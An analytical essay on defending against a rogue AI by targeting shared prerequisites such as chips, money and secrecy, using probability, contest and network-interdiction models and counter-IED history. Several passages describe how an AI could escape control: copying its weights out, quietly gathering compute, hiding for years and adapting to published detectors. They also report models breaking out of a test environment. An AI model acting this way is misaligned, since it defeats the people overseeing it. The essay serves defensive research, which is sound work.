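# Defenses that target a rogue AI itself rather than each route it might take

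## The weakest-link argument and the idea of defending against the attacker

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against its developers' or operators' intent and outside their control. Writers on the danger usually describe routes to takeover, meaning particular ways such a system might come to dominate people. It could hack power grids and banks to shut them down, direct the making of an engineered pathogen, or persuade large numbers of people to act on its behalf.

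Most proposed protections are route-specific defenses, which block one route. Screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences, for example, makes the pathogen route harder but leaves hacking and persuasion as easy as before. A route-agnostic defense works against the attacker whatever route it chooses. The plainest example is cutting the AI off from the computers it runs on, because it can do none of these things without them. The case for route-agnostic defenses begins with the argument that route-specific ones are close to useless against a sufficiently capable opponent.

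### The weakest-link argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Many routes lead to takeover, and nobody can list them all.
2. An AI needs to succeed on only one of them.
3. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, would find the least defended route and take it.
4. Defenders who harden some routes and not others therefore divert the attack and gain little safety.

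The best-known proponents of this view are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to end in human extinction. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the chapter on a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence is titled "We'd Lose". Quirk's review of the book, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, summarizes the chapter's point as "many separate routes to victory, only one of which needs to succeed", and warns that readers who find one scenario implausible may miss it. In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6*, Yudkowsky and Soares call it "a dicey affair" to try to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs.

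MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that the routes cannot be listed: "Predicting the specifics of what an ASI would do seems impossible today" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). MIRI does not consider this a reason for optimism, because many different pathways appear to lead to catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took a related view a decade earlier in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Brundage (2015) reviewed in *Taking superintelligence seriously*. Bostrom wrote of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete domination. An AI with such a lead would not depend on any single plan. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI prepares in secret before it acts openly.

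MIRI uses Stockfish, the top chess program, to illustrate why the AI would find the gap. When a player obstructs one of its plans, Stockfish will "immediately change its plans to skillfully account for the obstacle". Yudkowsky described the same tendency in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an essay on the different problem of trying to repair an AI's goals by forbidding bad behaviors one at a time. If designers want an AI to make people happy but forbid it to administer heroin, its search is likely to settle on some other chemical or trick that does nearly the same thing. Yudkowsky expects this when the AI chooses actions by their consequences and the range of possible actions is too complex for anyone to describe every close substitute for the forbidden one. The problem does not arise in tic-tac-toe, where anyone can check that no other square works just like the center.

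The essay is about an AI's goals rather than society's defenses, but the analogy is close, because in both cases patching works badly when nobody can list everything that needs it. Yudkowsky's remedy is to confine the AI to an approved set of strategies instead of allowing everything not on a blacklist. A rule that only registered data centers may run powerful models is a similar whitelist, unlike a patch for a power grid, which adds one more item to a blacklist.

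Yudkowsky also doubts that people will defend even the routes they can foresee. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, he asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. The complaint is reasonable, but it applies equally to defenses that target the AI itself, which also have to exist before anyone needs them.

Other writers reject the conclusion or think it unproven. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book treats it as an open question whether a misaligned AI would overthrow humanity. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) claims that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence and that detection matters more than prevention. A narrower objection grants that the AI would be as cunning as Yudkowsky and Soares say, but holds that the routes have a good deal in common, so hardening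 one also affects others.

### What the routes share

A prerequisite is something the attacker needs for many or all routes, such as an account with a company that rents out servers. A chokepoint is a prerequisite that comes from few enough providers for someone to watch or withhold it. Advanced AI chips are the usual example, because only a few dozen factories make them.

An AI must run on hardware, whatever route it takes. Most plans also require accounts, money, labor, time and secrecy, but a sufficiently resourceful system might do without some of these.

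| Prerequisite | Strict or common | How an AI might reduce the need |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Strict | Run more efficiently, or use other people's machines |
| Electricity | Strict | Leave the supply to whoever hosts the hardware |
| Accounts and credentials | Common | Exploit software flaws instead of logging in |
| Money | Common | Steal computing time, or use what an employer already pays for |
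| Labor | Some labor is strict; human labor is common | Put copies of itself to work, or use robots |
| Time | Strict, but the amount varies enormously | Work faster, or on many tasks at once |
| Secrecy | Common | Act when discovery comes too late to matter |

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) used 14 interviews with specialists in security, investigation and AI safety to write what they believe is the first formal threat profile of a rogue AI. In the profile, an escaped agent accumulates compute (the chips and servers on which AI systems are trained and run), labor, finance, energy and physical infrastructure. They think infrastructure is worth watching because it has physical constraints that an agent cannot fully escape, even when the agent's outputs look normal.

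In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) likewise regard compute as the main point at which governments can intervene. All three work at MIRI, which expects a superintelligence to win, and their main aim is to stop the advance of AI before such a system exists. They warn that regulating dangerous AI after deployment would require much more invasive measures and "may not be possible at all".

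A rogue AI has to run on chips, but it may not need many. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent could produce 5 million tokens (fragments of words) a day for about $75. At that price a single agent needs little money, and one that breaks into other people's servers needs none. An agent can even work from an ordinary laptop if it calls a commercial model over the internet, although the model itself still runs on the provider's chips. More ambitious plans require more chips. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes a scenario in which AI systems with merely human-like research and planning abilities coordinate to overthrow humanity. The number of chips they would need grows with the number of copies running.

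Labor is a less strict requirement. According to The Spectator, Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first. Copies of the AI could take over the digital work, but they need compute, so a shortage of chips would limit how many copies could run.

The slower a rogue AI's plan, the more it depends on secrecy, because defenders have more time to discover it. Bollinger and colleagues observe that human campaigns unfold over weeks or months, while an AI could acquire resources within hours. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* describes the opposite case, a digital agent patient enough to stay hidden for a very long time. A fast plan can stop relying on secrecy near the end, but only if the AI already has the hardware it needs. Arguments that an AI could improve itself very fast depend largely on how little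 hardware and time it would need to do so.

The weakest-link argument still applies here, but less strongly. An AI that can find the least defended route can also look for the least careful supplier, and one lax cloud company may undo the precautions of the rest. But defenders can count the makers of advanced chips, which they cannot do with routes. How much they gain from defending a chokepoint depends on what share of routes pass through it and how likely the AI is to get past it.

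### The precedent in computer security

Network defenders had their own weakest-link argument, that an intruder needs only one flaw while the defender must fix them all. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, who worked at the defense contractor Lockheed Martin, disputed it in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011). They wrote about well-funded groups that returned to the same targets for years, often through software flaws that defenders did not yet know about and so could not patch.

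Hutchins and colleagues divided an intrusion into seven stages, which they called the "intrusion kill chain". The intruder researches a target (reconnaissance), hides malicious code in a document or other file (weaponization), sends it (delivery) and triggers it (exploitation). The code then plants a lasting back door (installation) and contacts an outside server for orders (command and control). The intruder cannot steal or damage anything until the last stage (actions on objectives). Because the intruder must complete every stage, "just one mitigation breaks the chain". The researchers concluded that such attackers have no inherent advantage.

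Both arguments can be true at once. An attacker needs only one of the possible routes, but it must complete every stage of that route. A defender therefore does best by defending a stage that many routes share.

Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three intrusion attempts by one group over seven months. In December the defenders blocked the delivery, examined the attack, and found a previously unknown exploit in it. In March the group got past the earlier defenses by changing its packaging and delivery servers, but it used the same exploit, which the defenders were now ready for. By June the defenders had protections at every stage from weaponization to command and control. The method depends on intruders reusing tools and servers, which they do because new ones cost money. Each reuse gives the defender something to recognize.

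In *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), the security analyst David Bianco ranked the signs that can reveal an attacker by how much trouble attackers have when defenders detect and block them. At the bottom are file hashes, short codes that identify an exact file, which an attacker can defeat by changing a single bit of the file. Internet addresses come next, and an attacker can change those with almost no effort. Domain names take slightly more, since someone must register and host them. Above these are the traces that an attacker's software leaves on networks and machines, and then the tools themselves, which take real time to replace. At the top are tactics, techniques and procedures, the attacker's habits of working. An attacker who can no longer use enough of these must give up or start from scratch. Bianco complained that after a major report on a Chinese hacking group, defenders searched their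 networks for the group's domain names and paid less attention to how its tools behaved, which was the reverse of what the ranking implied. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) developed the ranking into a method for building detectors that are harder to evade.

Neither scheme fully applies to AI. An AI that writes software quickly may be able to develop new tools, and perhaps new techniques, with little effort, so defenses at the upper levels of the pyramid could hinder it much less than they hinder a human group. Writing software quickly does not make chips and electricity similarly easy to obtain, which is a reason to add physical prerequisites above Bianco's highest level. The kill chain also depends on defenders learning from repeated attacks, but an AI takeover might succeed on the first attempt.

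Lockheed Martin's own experience suggests a further difficulty, which is that breaking one link is enough only if somebody notices the attack. Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013) recounts how an intruder entered the company's network in 2011 with legitimate credentials. The company repelled the attack, but staff at first took the intruder for a new person in the department. "We almost missed it," its director of cybersecurity said.

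### Inside and outside the developer's data centers

The problem of legitimate access is worst when the AI is still on its developer's own computers. The evaluation group METR calls a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission a "rogue deployment", which may be on the developer's computers or elsewhere. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

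Inside the developer's data centers, an AI already has working credentials, as well as hardware and electricity that someone else pays for, but it lacks secrecy. The developer owns the machines, can record what the AI does and can switch them off, if someone sees a reason to. Bollinger and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with an AI that a ministry or hospital has deployed and given wide powers. They call such a system "already home". Intrusion analysis finds no break-in because the institution deployed the system itself.

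An AI that has spread outside its developer's systems must find machines to run on and keep them. This usually means dealing with cloud companies, payment firms or hired workers, any of whom might notice something wrong. But no single company can switch off every copy.

Bollinger and colleagues imagine an AI crossing from one setting to the other. It obtains extra computing time through requests that look routine, then uses compromised credentials to copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to outside servers. By the time researchers try to isolate it, several copies are running elsewhere, and it pays for more computing with rewards for reporting software bugs. The settings differ in where the AI runs, not where its actions take effect. For example, ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reports that the OpenAI models that broke into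 the servers of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 started from OpenAI's own test environment.

Four route-agnostic defenses follow from the list of prerequisites. The first is to detect unexplained resource acquisition by looking for computing time, credentials or services that nobody can account for. The second is to control compute by tracking advanced chips and limiting who can use large numbers of them. The third is to check who controls the accounts that pay for servers and workers, and to freeze those that no real customer controls. The fourth is to make sure that people can still shut a system down when it works to prevent them. Detection and shutdown matter in both settings, whereas financial controls are of little use until the AI starts paying its own expenses.

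## When one shared defense beats hardening every route

A small probability model shows why defending a chokepoint can achieve more than hardening every route, and what it takes for that to hold.

### Fifty routes and one chokepoint

Suppose a rogue AI has n routes to takeover, each route works with probability p, and the result on one has no bearing on the others. The AI tries them all and needs one success. It fails only if every route fails, so its chance of takeover is

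1 − (1 − p)^n

With 50 routes that each work one time in twenty (n = 50, p = 0.05), the AI has a 92% chance that at least one works. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Halving p on all 50 routes would take an enormous program covering power grids, DNA suppliers, banks and much else, and it would lower the AI's chance only to 72%.

Alternatively, the defenders could leave the routes as they are and add one shared defense, such as a control on chips, that the AI must get past to use any of the 50. Suppose the bypass probability, q, which is the chance that the AI gets past this defense, is 0.2. The benefit depends on whether the AI faces the defense only once or anew on each route.

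If it faces the defense once, it either gets past and has all 50 routes open to it, or fails and has none. Its chance of takeover is

q × [1 − (1 − p)^n]

which is a fifth of 92%, or about 18%. To do as well by hardening routes, the defenders would have to cut p from 5% to about 0.4% on every one of them.

If the AI faces the defense afresh on each route, every route now requires two successes, and works with probability p × q, or 1%. But the AI still has 50 tries, so its chance is

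1 − (1 − pq)^n

or about 39%. The defense is equally strong in both cases and stops the AI four times out of five. When the AI faces it only once, a failure closes every route together. When it faces the defense on each route, a failure on the pathogen route leaves it free to try its luck with the power grid. The gap grows with the number of routes. With 500 of them, an AI that gets a fresh try on each has a better than 99% chance, while an AI that must pass a single test can never do better than 20%. Defenders with a defense of that kind do not need to know how many routes there are, which answers part of MIRI's argument that nobody can list them.

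Seizing all the machines that an AI runs on comes close to a single test. A bank's check on new customers is more like a repeated one, since an applicant whom one bank refuses can go to another. Persistence can also wear down a defense that guards every route at once. If each attempt to get past it works with probability 0.2, and failing costs nothing, three independent attempts succeed 49% of the time and ten succeed 89% of the time. The q in the formula therefore has to be the AI's chance over all the attempts it has time to make. (A second shared defense would multiply the chance by its own q, but only if the two do not fail together.)

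### Coverage

Coverage is the share of routes that pass through a given chokepoint, and so far it has been 100%. Suppose instead that 5 of the 50 routes avoid the chokepoint. The AI now fails only if those five routes all fail and it also gets nowhere on the other 45. With m routes uncovered, its chance is

1 − (1 − p)^m × {1 − q × [1 − (1 − p)^(n − m)]}

For m = 5 this is about 37%, twice the figure for full coverage. Losing a tenth of the coverage does as much harm as doubling the bypass probability from 0.2 to 0.4. Even with a perfect chokepoint, the AI would have a 23% chance of succeeding through the five open routes, so a perfect defense with 90% coverage is worse than one that covers every route but has a bypass probability of 0.2.

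| Defense | AI's chance of takeover |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| p halved on all 50 routes | 72% |
| Shared defense (q = 0.2), faced afresh on each route | 39% |
| Shared defense (q = 0.2), faced once | 18% |
| The same, but 5 routes avoid it | 37% |
| The same, with p halved on the 45 covered routes | 33% |
| The same, with p halved on the 5 uncovered routes instead | 28% |

The last two rows show where route-specific defenses are still worthwhile. Once a chokepoint is in place, hardening the five routes that avoid it helps more than hardening the 45 that pass through it.

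### Choice, learning and time

This model assumes the AI tries every route. A cautious AI might instead make a single attempt, on the route with the best odds. If the defenders have hardened 49 routes and left one with a 5% chance of success, the AI's chance is 5%, no matter how well the other 49 are defended. A shared defense in front of all 50 would cut that to 1%. But if it left one route uncovered, the AI would choose that route and its chance would return to 5%. So when the AI can choose its route, covering every route matters more, and covering only some of them may not help at all.

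The model also assumes the AI can fail 49 times without consequence. Suppose instead that each failed attempt gives the defenders a one-in-five chance of finding the AI and shutting it down for good. If it tries the routes one after another, its overall chance of success drops from 92% to about 21%, even with no other defense. This is nearly as good as the chokepoint. An AI that studies its failures will have better odds on later routes, but defenders who study them may recognize the next attempt, as the Lockheed Martin analysts did. The time available limits how many attempts the AI can make and how much either side can learn between them.

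### Hardening targets or protecting them all

Economists and engineers who study terrorism have examined the attacker's choice in more detail. In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier (2005) presents a model developed with Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson. A defender divides resources among several targets, and the attacker sees how they were divided before choosing one target to attack. An attack on target i succeeds with probability p_i and is worth a_i to the attacker, who picks the target with the highest a_i × p_i. The defender does not know the values a_i. Bier notes that the "targets" can also be different kinds of attack on one place, such as a nuclear and a biological attack on the same city, so the model applies to routes as well.

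In this model, hardening one target makes an attack on the others more likely. A target can even be too secure, if its defenses divert the attacker to a more valuable one. As the number of targets grows, the defender can reduce the chance of a successful attack at reasonable cost only if the number of valuable targets is bounded. This is close to a formal version of the claim that hardening society route by route is futile, but it applies only if the number of routes worth taking keeps growing. Defending each route can still be worthwhile when there are only a few.

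In Bier's model, the attacker's choice of target depends on the relative probabilities of success. A shared defense that cuts them all by the same factor leaves their ratios unchanged, so it does not push the attacker toward a different target. A company that hardens only its own defenses pushes the attacker toward its neighbors and does not bear the resulting harm. This is why defenders in the model do better when one authority allocates the resources than when each owner decides alone.

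Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, added the option of spending on border defense, intelligence or counterterrorist operations, which protect every site if they succeed. Haphuriwat and Bier (2011), in *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection*, introduced the names now in use: "target hardening" for protecting sites individually, and "overarching protection" for covering them collectively through measures such as border security, public health, emergency response or intelligence. They observed that officials find it fairly easy to choose which sites to harden, but hard to compare a stronger fence with a lower chance that someone smuggles a weapon over the border. Their model divides a budget between the two kinds of protection, accounting for both deliberate attacks and natural disasters. When they applied it to critical assets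 in Wisconsin, its allocation was in some cases substantially better than the historical one.

A later model offers a simple way to work out when each kind of protection wins. In Yolmeh, Baykal-Gürsoy and Bier's *A Decomposable Resource Allocation Model with Generalized Overarching Protections*, an attacker must breach every layer around an asset to destroy it. The expected damage is therefore the asset's value multiplied by the chance of breaching each layer, and the attacker goes wherever that product is largest. Spending an amount x on a layer lowers the chance of a breach to

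[α / (α + x)]^κ

where κ sets how steeply the chance falls and α sets how much money it takes. In their numerical tests, Yolmeh and colleagues set κ to 7 for every layer, with α at 0.01 for hardening one asset and at 1 for a protection that covers whole cities. The wide protection thus costs 100 times as much as hardening one asset equally well.

Suppose all the assets are equally valuable and the defender must put the whole budget into one kind of protection. With those settings, hardening is better for fewer than 100 assets and the shared defense is better for more than 100. In general, the shared defense is better if it costs less than giving every asset the same protection separately. A defender who can mix the two will often want some of each, because the breach probabilities multiply. But with a budget of 1 in the same units, the defender should spend nothing on hardening once there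 are more than 200 assets. Hardening does best when a few assets are worth much more than the rest, because the attacker will want those and the defender can concentrate on them.

Routes to takeover look more like the case of many equal assets, since each ends in the same loss. This favors shared defenses, provided they actually protect against many routes. Yolmeh and colleagues criticize most earlier models for assuming a single protection that covers every target. They note that money for border security goes to particular points of entry and mainly benefits the areas nearby. Their model therefore lets each overarching protection cover only some of the assets, which is the same idea as coverage.

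Bier and Gutfraind (2019), in *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience*, propose an index for deciding whether defense is worthwhile in the first place. They call a system defensible if a modest investment greatly improves the outcome. If U is the system's full value, V(a,b) its value after an attack of strength a against a defense of size b, and V(a,0) its value after the same attack with no added defense, then defensibility is

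D = [V(a,b) − V(a,0)] / U

If the world in the 50-route example is worth 1 without a takeover and 0 after one, halving p on every route gives an expected value of 0.21, while the shared defense that the AI faces once gives 0.74. This comparison is fair only if the two cost the same, and a global system of chip controls would be expensive.

Bier and Gutfraind say that knife and car attacks are nearly impossible to stop by hardening, because the attacker can always find a weak target. They also report that hardening even a significant percentage of an electricity system may do little to reduce the damage from an intelligent attack. Where defensibility is low, they recommend other strategies, such as deterrence through retaliation or good emergency response. Neither would help much against an AI that had already taken over, so low defensibility is a more serious problem with rogue AI than in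 counterterrorism.

### Defending every front

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, study a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. They find that if there are many fronts, the defender's payoff is zero, even if the defender has an advantage on each one. Sometimes the defender does best to surrender without spending anything.

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, set out the mathematics. Both sides decide at the same moment how much costly effort to put into each front. A side's chance of winning a front is its share of the total effort spent there. The defender values holding everything at v_D, and the attacker values a breakthrough at v_A. With n fronts, the defender is sure to fight only if

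v_D ≥ (n − 1) × v_A

Otherwise it fights with probability v_D / [(n − 1) × v_A] and gives up the rest of the time.

With 50 fronts, then, the defender must care 49 times as much as the attacker before it will always fight. If the two care equally, it fights one time in 49. When it does fight, it spends 49 times as much as the attacker on every front but still holds all 50 only 36% of the time, so its overall chance of survival is below 1%.

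A chokepoint helps by reducing the number of fronts. If there were only one front, two equally motivated sides would each win half the time. If five routes avoided the chokepoint, there would be six fronts (counting the loss of the chokepoint as decisive), and the defender's chance of winning would fall from 50% to about 7%. Incomplete coverage hurts the defender more here than in the 50-route model because it also weakens the defender's will to fight, and a defender with six fronts surrenders four times out of five.

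These results depend on the rule that decides who wins each target. Kovenock and colleagues compare the rule above, in which luck plays a part, with one in which the side that commits more force to a target always wins it. In theory, the attacker should strike every target when luck plays a part, and at most one, chosen at random, when the stronger side always wins. The researchers had 96 students play both versions with four targets. The attackers did as predicted when the stronger side always won. When luck played a part, they still attacked at most one target more than half the time, and all four less than a quarter of the time. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that people find it natural to concentrate on one target when a single success is enough.

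The timing of attacks also matters. *A Note on a Comparison of Simultaneous and Sequential Colonel Blotto Games* (2012) models an attacker that can attack every front at once or one at a time, and finds that a rational attacker chooses one at a time, which lets it stop spending resources as soon as it wins. For a rogue AI, this makes a series of attempts more plausible than 50 at once, and defenders would have a chance to catch it between attempts.

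### Finding the smallest cut

The contest models take the number of fronts as given. Network interdiction, the study of where to cut a network so that an enemy cannot use it, offers a way to look for the chokepoint. In the standard formulation, Kevin Wood's *Deterministic network interdiction* (1993), an enemy sends as much as possible through a network of limited capacity while an "interdictor" with limited resources breaks links to reduce the flow.

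Royset and Wood (2007) explain the mathematics in *Solving the Bi-Objective Maximum-Flow Network-Interdiction Problem*. Each link in a network from a source to a destination has a capacity and requires some amount of resources to destroy, such as the number of air sorties needed to bring down a bridge. A cut is a set of links whose removal leaves no path from source to destination. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the maximum flow through the network equals the smallest total capacity of any cut. To find how to stop all flow with the fewest resources, an analyst replaces each link's capacity with the resources needed to destroy it and finds the cut with the smallest total. One of the earliest applications, in the 1950s, concerned rail traffic from the Soviet Union into eastern Europe.

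If 50 routes lead from a rogue AI to takeover and each takes 1 unit of effort to block, blocking them separately takes 50 units. If all of them first pass through one link, such as the supply of chips, and breaking that link takes 10 units, then 10 units are enough to block every route. If five of the routes bypass the link, the defense must also block those five, which brings the total to 15. The complete defense that takes the least effort therefore includes route-specific measures only for the routes that bypass the shared link.

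Choosing which links to break is harder when the defender's budget is too small for a complete cut. Royset and Wood note that this problem is strongly NP-complete even if every link takes the same resources to break, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. A partial cut may also be less useful against an AI than against an army. Halving rail traffic halves an army's supplies, but a plan that needs only one small agent and a rented server can go ahead with very little traffic. A partial cut would do more against plans that require thousands of copies of the AI.

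Sometimes the defender can watch links but not break them. In Washburn and Wood's *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* (1995), an evader picks a path through a network and an inspector picks one link to watch, knowing how likely it is to spot the evader there. Each does best by choosing at random, with fixed odds, so that the other can't predict the choice. A smaller cut helps the inspector here too, because every path crosses the cut somewhere. An inspector who picks evenly among the six links of a cut will watch a link on the evader's path at least one time in six, and one whose cut is a single link will do so every time.

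Interdiction models of this kind assume a fixed network, but smugglers change theirs. *Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system* reports that cocaine shipments through Central America to the United States continued to rise despite a long history of US-led interdiction. Its simulation, NarcoLogic, models how traffickers adapt their operations in response. When an opponent can add links, a cut lasts only as long as it takes to build a way around it. New chip factories take longer to build than new smuggling routes, which is the best reason to think that a cut at chip production would last longer.

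### An attacker smarter than the defender

These models deal with terrorists, armies and smugglers, but they do not assume that the attacker is stupid. Bier's attacker sees every defense and always picks the best target, so extra intelligence would not improve its choice. A superintelligence would have different odds and costs, and it would know of routes that the defenders had missed.

As the AI's odds on each route improve, hardening the routes stops helping before a shared defense does. If each of the 50 routes works half the time, takeover is practically certain, and it remains so after the defenders halve p on every route. A shared defense still helps, but the AI's chance of takeover is then almost exactly q, its chance of getting past that defense. If q is 90%, the chance of takeover is also about 90%. The model gives a reason to spend on the shared defense before the routes, but it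 doesn't show that the shared defense would be strong enough. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate q for an opponent more capable than any that defenders have faced.

In the contest over many fronts, an AI that needs a tenth of the resources for each unit of effort also behaves like an attacker who values victory ten times as highly. With 50 fronts, the defender would have to value victory 490 times as much as the AI does, rather than 49 times, before it was sure to fight.

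In Bier's model, the defender prefers to make its defenses public because visible defenses influence which target the attacker chooses. That result probably does not carry over to a rogue AI. The model assumes that the chance of breaching a defense depends only on how much the defender has spent, so reading about the defense does not help anyone break it. An AI that read a description of a detector might be able to adapt its behavior to evade it. Disclosing that a defense exists could still deter an attack, but publishing how it works would be risky.

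Unknown routes are the most serious difficulty, because defenders may lack the map that the interdictor has in a network model. The AI's need for hardware makes the map less important, but defenders still have to know where the hardware is. In the 50-route example, defenders who believed their coverage was complete would put the risk at 18%. If five routes avoided the chokepoint without their knowledge, the true figure would be 37%, and their calculation would not reveal the error.

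## Attack the network: what counter-IED and counterterrorism campaigns achieved

The US military has tried both kinds of defense on the same opponents. In Iraq and Afghanistan, it bought armor, jammers and detectors to protect troops from homemade bombs (improvised explosive devices, or IEDs). It also went after the people, money and supplies behind the bombs, a doctrine soldiers called "attack the network".

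IEDs killed more than 3,500 Americans, accounting for 60% of all US fatalities in Iraq and half of those in Afghanistan, according to Shell's *How the IED Won* (2017). In 2006 the Pentagon set up the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO), which had three lines of work: "attack the network" (going after the groups that made bombing possible), "defeat the device" (dealing with bombs already in place), and "train the force" (teaching troops to cope with bombs). Congress gave JIEDDO more than $18 billion through 2011, and a separate program for blast-resistant vehicles received over $40 billion.

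### Why blocking the bombs was not enough

Defeating the device was a defense against specific routes of attack, and insurgents kept finding ways around it. *Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese et al., 2018) describes several rounds of this in Afghanistan. Troops pushed rollers ahead of their vehicles to set off pressure-plate bombs early, so the insurgents moved the explosive back from the plate, and it went off under the vehicle behind the roller. When metal detectors arrived in large numbers, the Taliban built bombs with little or no metal. JIEDDO spent $2.3 billion on a jammer against bombs triggered by two-way radios and garage-door openers, and the insurgents switched to another trigger that cost about as much as the old ones.

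Trebbi and colleagues then measured the overall result, using declassified military records of 94,679 IED events in Afghanistan from 2006 to 2014. The records cover 36,681 explosions, 43,420 bombs that troops neutralized, and 14,578 discoveries of hidden bombs or bomb materials. The share of bombs that exploded did not fall over the period, and the share of explosions that caused casualties among coalition troops did not fall either, despite the better armor.

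The equipment may still have kept casualty rates from rising. Trebbi and colleagues could not observe what would have happened without it, but casualty rates rose among Afghan police and unsupported Afghan army units, which had fewer countermeasures. Shell, a navy bomb-disposal officer who served in both wars, reports better results from Iraq, where the number of IED attacks needed to cause one casualty rose from five to 20. But a $265 bomb could still disable a $525,000 armored vehicle, and bombs got cheaper as defenses got more expensive.

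The case for attacking the network was that the people behind the bombs would be harder to replace than a trigger. A JIEDDO official told AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, that Iraq had 160 groups of people using IEDs.

### The targeting cycle

Special operations forces developed the method that became the core of the doctrine. Flynn, Juergens and Cantrell (2008), in *Employing ISR*, describe it from their side (ISR is intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance). They list five steps:

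1. **Find.** An informant, a prisoner or an intercepted call gives analysts a starting point, such as a house or a phone.
2. **Fix.** Aircraft watch the target until analysts know exactly where it is.
3. **Finish.** Troops capture or kill the person.
4. **Exploit.** They search the site and question prisoners, collecting phones, computers, papers and financial records.
5. **Analyze.** Analysts work out what this reveals about the network, which gives them new starting points.

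A later version, F3EAD, adds "disseminate", which means passing the results to others who can use them. Soldiers pronounce the acronym "feed", according to Small Wars Journal.

Flynn and colleagues call exploitation and analysis the main effort. The task force valued raids more for the leads they produced than for the people they removed, so it normally preferred capture to killing. The method also required concentrating surveillance aircraft rather than sharing them evenly among units. The task force usually kept three over a target area around the clock and let other units go without. Finding Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, took more than 600 hours of surveillance. Analysts often delayed a strike to see whom the target met, accepting that they might lose him.

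The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Threat Networks* (2016) turned this experience into general doctrine. It describes a network as people, places or objects (nodes) joined by relationships (links). A commander can cut off the network's supply of recruits, weapons and transport, remove its leaders, split it by removing the nodes that connect it, or counter its propaganda. Planners score possible targets on seven factors, including how readily the network can recover from the loss ("recuperability"). The doctrine warns that removing a single leader from an adaptive network has historically had only short-term effects. It therefore recommends continuous pressure on many nodes at once, partly because a network that reorganizes after a loss exposes more of its members.

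### What auditors could establish

It is hard to tell whether any of this reduced bombing. By 2008, JIEDDO had grown to 3,000 people and was spending over $4 billion a year. *House Questions Joint IED Success Claims* (2008) reported that congressional investigators had concluded it was "impossible to demonstrate" which of JIEDDO's programs were effective.

*Warfighter Support* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, looked into the reasons. JIEDDO officials told GAO that they had "extreme difficulty" gauging their effect because they could not establish a statistical link between their efforts and the trend in bombings. JIEDDO measured outputs, such as how fast it answered urgent requests, rather than results. Soldiers in combat had more urgent tasks than recording whether a new device worked, and headquarters staff saw little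 value in routine paperwork. GAO also examined the 56 most expensive of 497 projects. JIEDDO had exempted 26 of them from its own approval process. For 22 of the other 30, it did not show that it had followed every required step.

Two years later, GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2012) identified 17 actions or events since 2006 that should have produced or improved a strategy for countering IEDs. All either fell short of good planning practice or ended early. JIEDDO therefore had little basis for dividing its money between attacking networks, defeating devices and training troops. GAO later recorded that the Pentagon had defined its goals more precisely. But in 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general still found too little data to judge some projects, according to Military Times' *Effectiveness of some counter-IED efforts unproved, Pentagon report finds* (2016).

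Because the audits found poor measurement, JIEDDO's spending is not evidence that attacking the network works better than defeating the device. The audits also don't show that attacking the network failed.

### Three hundred raids a month

The most favorable evidence comes from Task Force 714, the special operations force that hunted al-Qaeda in Iraq. *The Irreducible Minimum* (Shultz 2018) describes how it changed. In August 2004 it carried out 18 raids, which its commander, General Stanley McChrystal, later said "couldn't make a dent" in the insurgency. It then brought analysts from the CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies into one organization with the raiding teams, and let lower-ranking members make decisions. In August 2006 it carried out 300 raids, and kept up that rate into 2009.

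McChrystal's force also changed its targets. It had begun with lists of top figures but came to see mid-level managers as "the guts" of the organization. They ran bomb workshops, finances, communications and arms supplies, and they were exposed because they had to move about and talk to others. McChrystal thought it was hopeless to look for the one critical person in each network. The force aimed to remove managers faster than the group could replace them, so that the replacements would be younger and less experienced. Admiral William McRaven, who served under McChrystal and later took over the command, said the task force could see a bomb-making unit's output fall after raids and how long the unit took to recover, and that it resumed the raids once the unit had recovered.

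Violent incidents across Iraq fell from nearly 1,800 a week in the summer of 2007 to fewer than 200 by the end of 2009. But in those years the United States also sent 30,000 more troops and adopted a new strategy for protecting civilians, and Sunni tribesmen turned against al-Qaeda in what became known as the Awakening. Raids alone don't explain the timing, since the task force was already carrying out 300 a month in August 2006 and violence rose for almost another year. McChrystal's team commanders said they could sense al-Qaeda weakening by the end of 2006, before the number of incidents fell. They may be right, but Shultz relies largely on interviews with the task force's own leaders.

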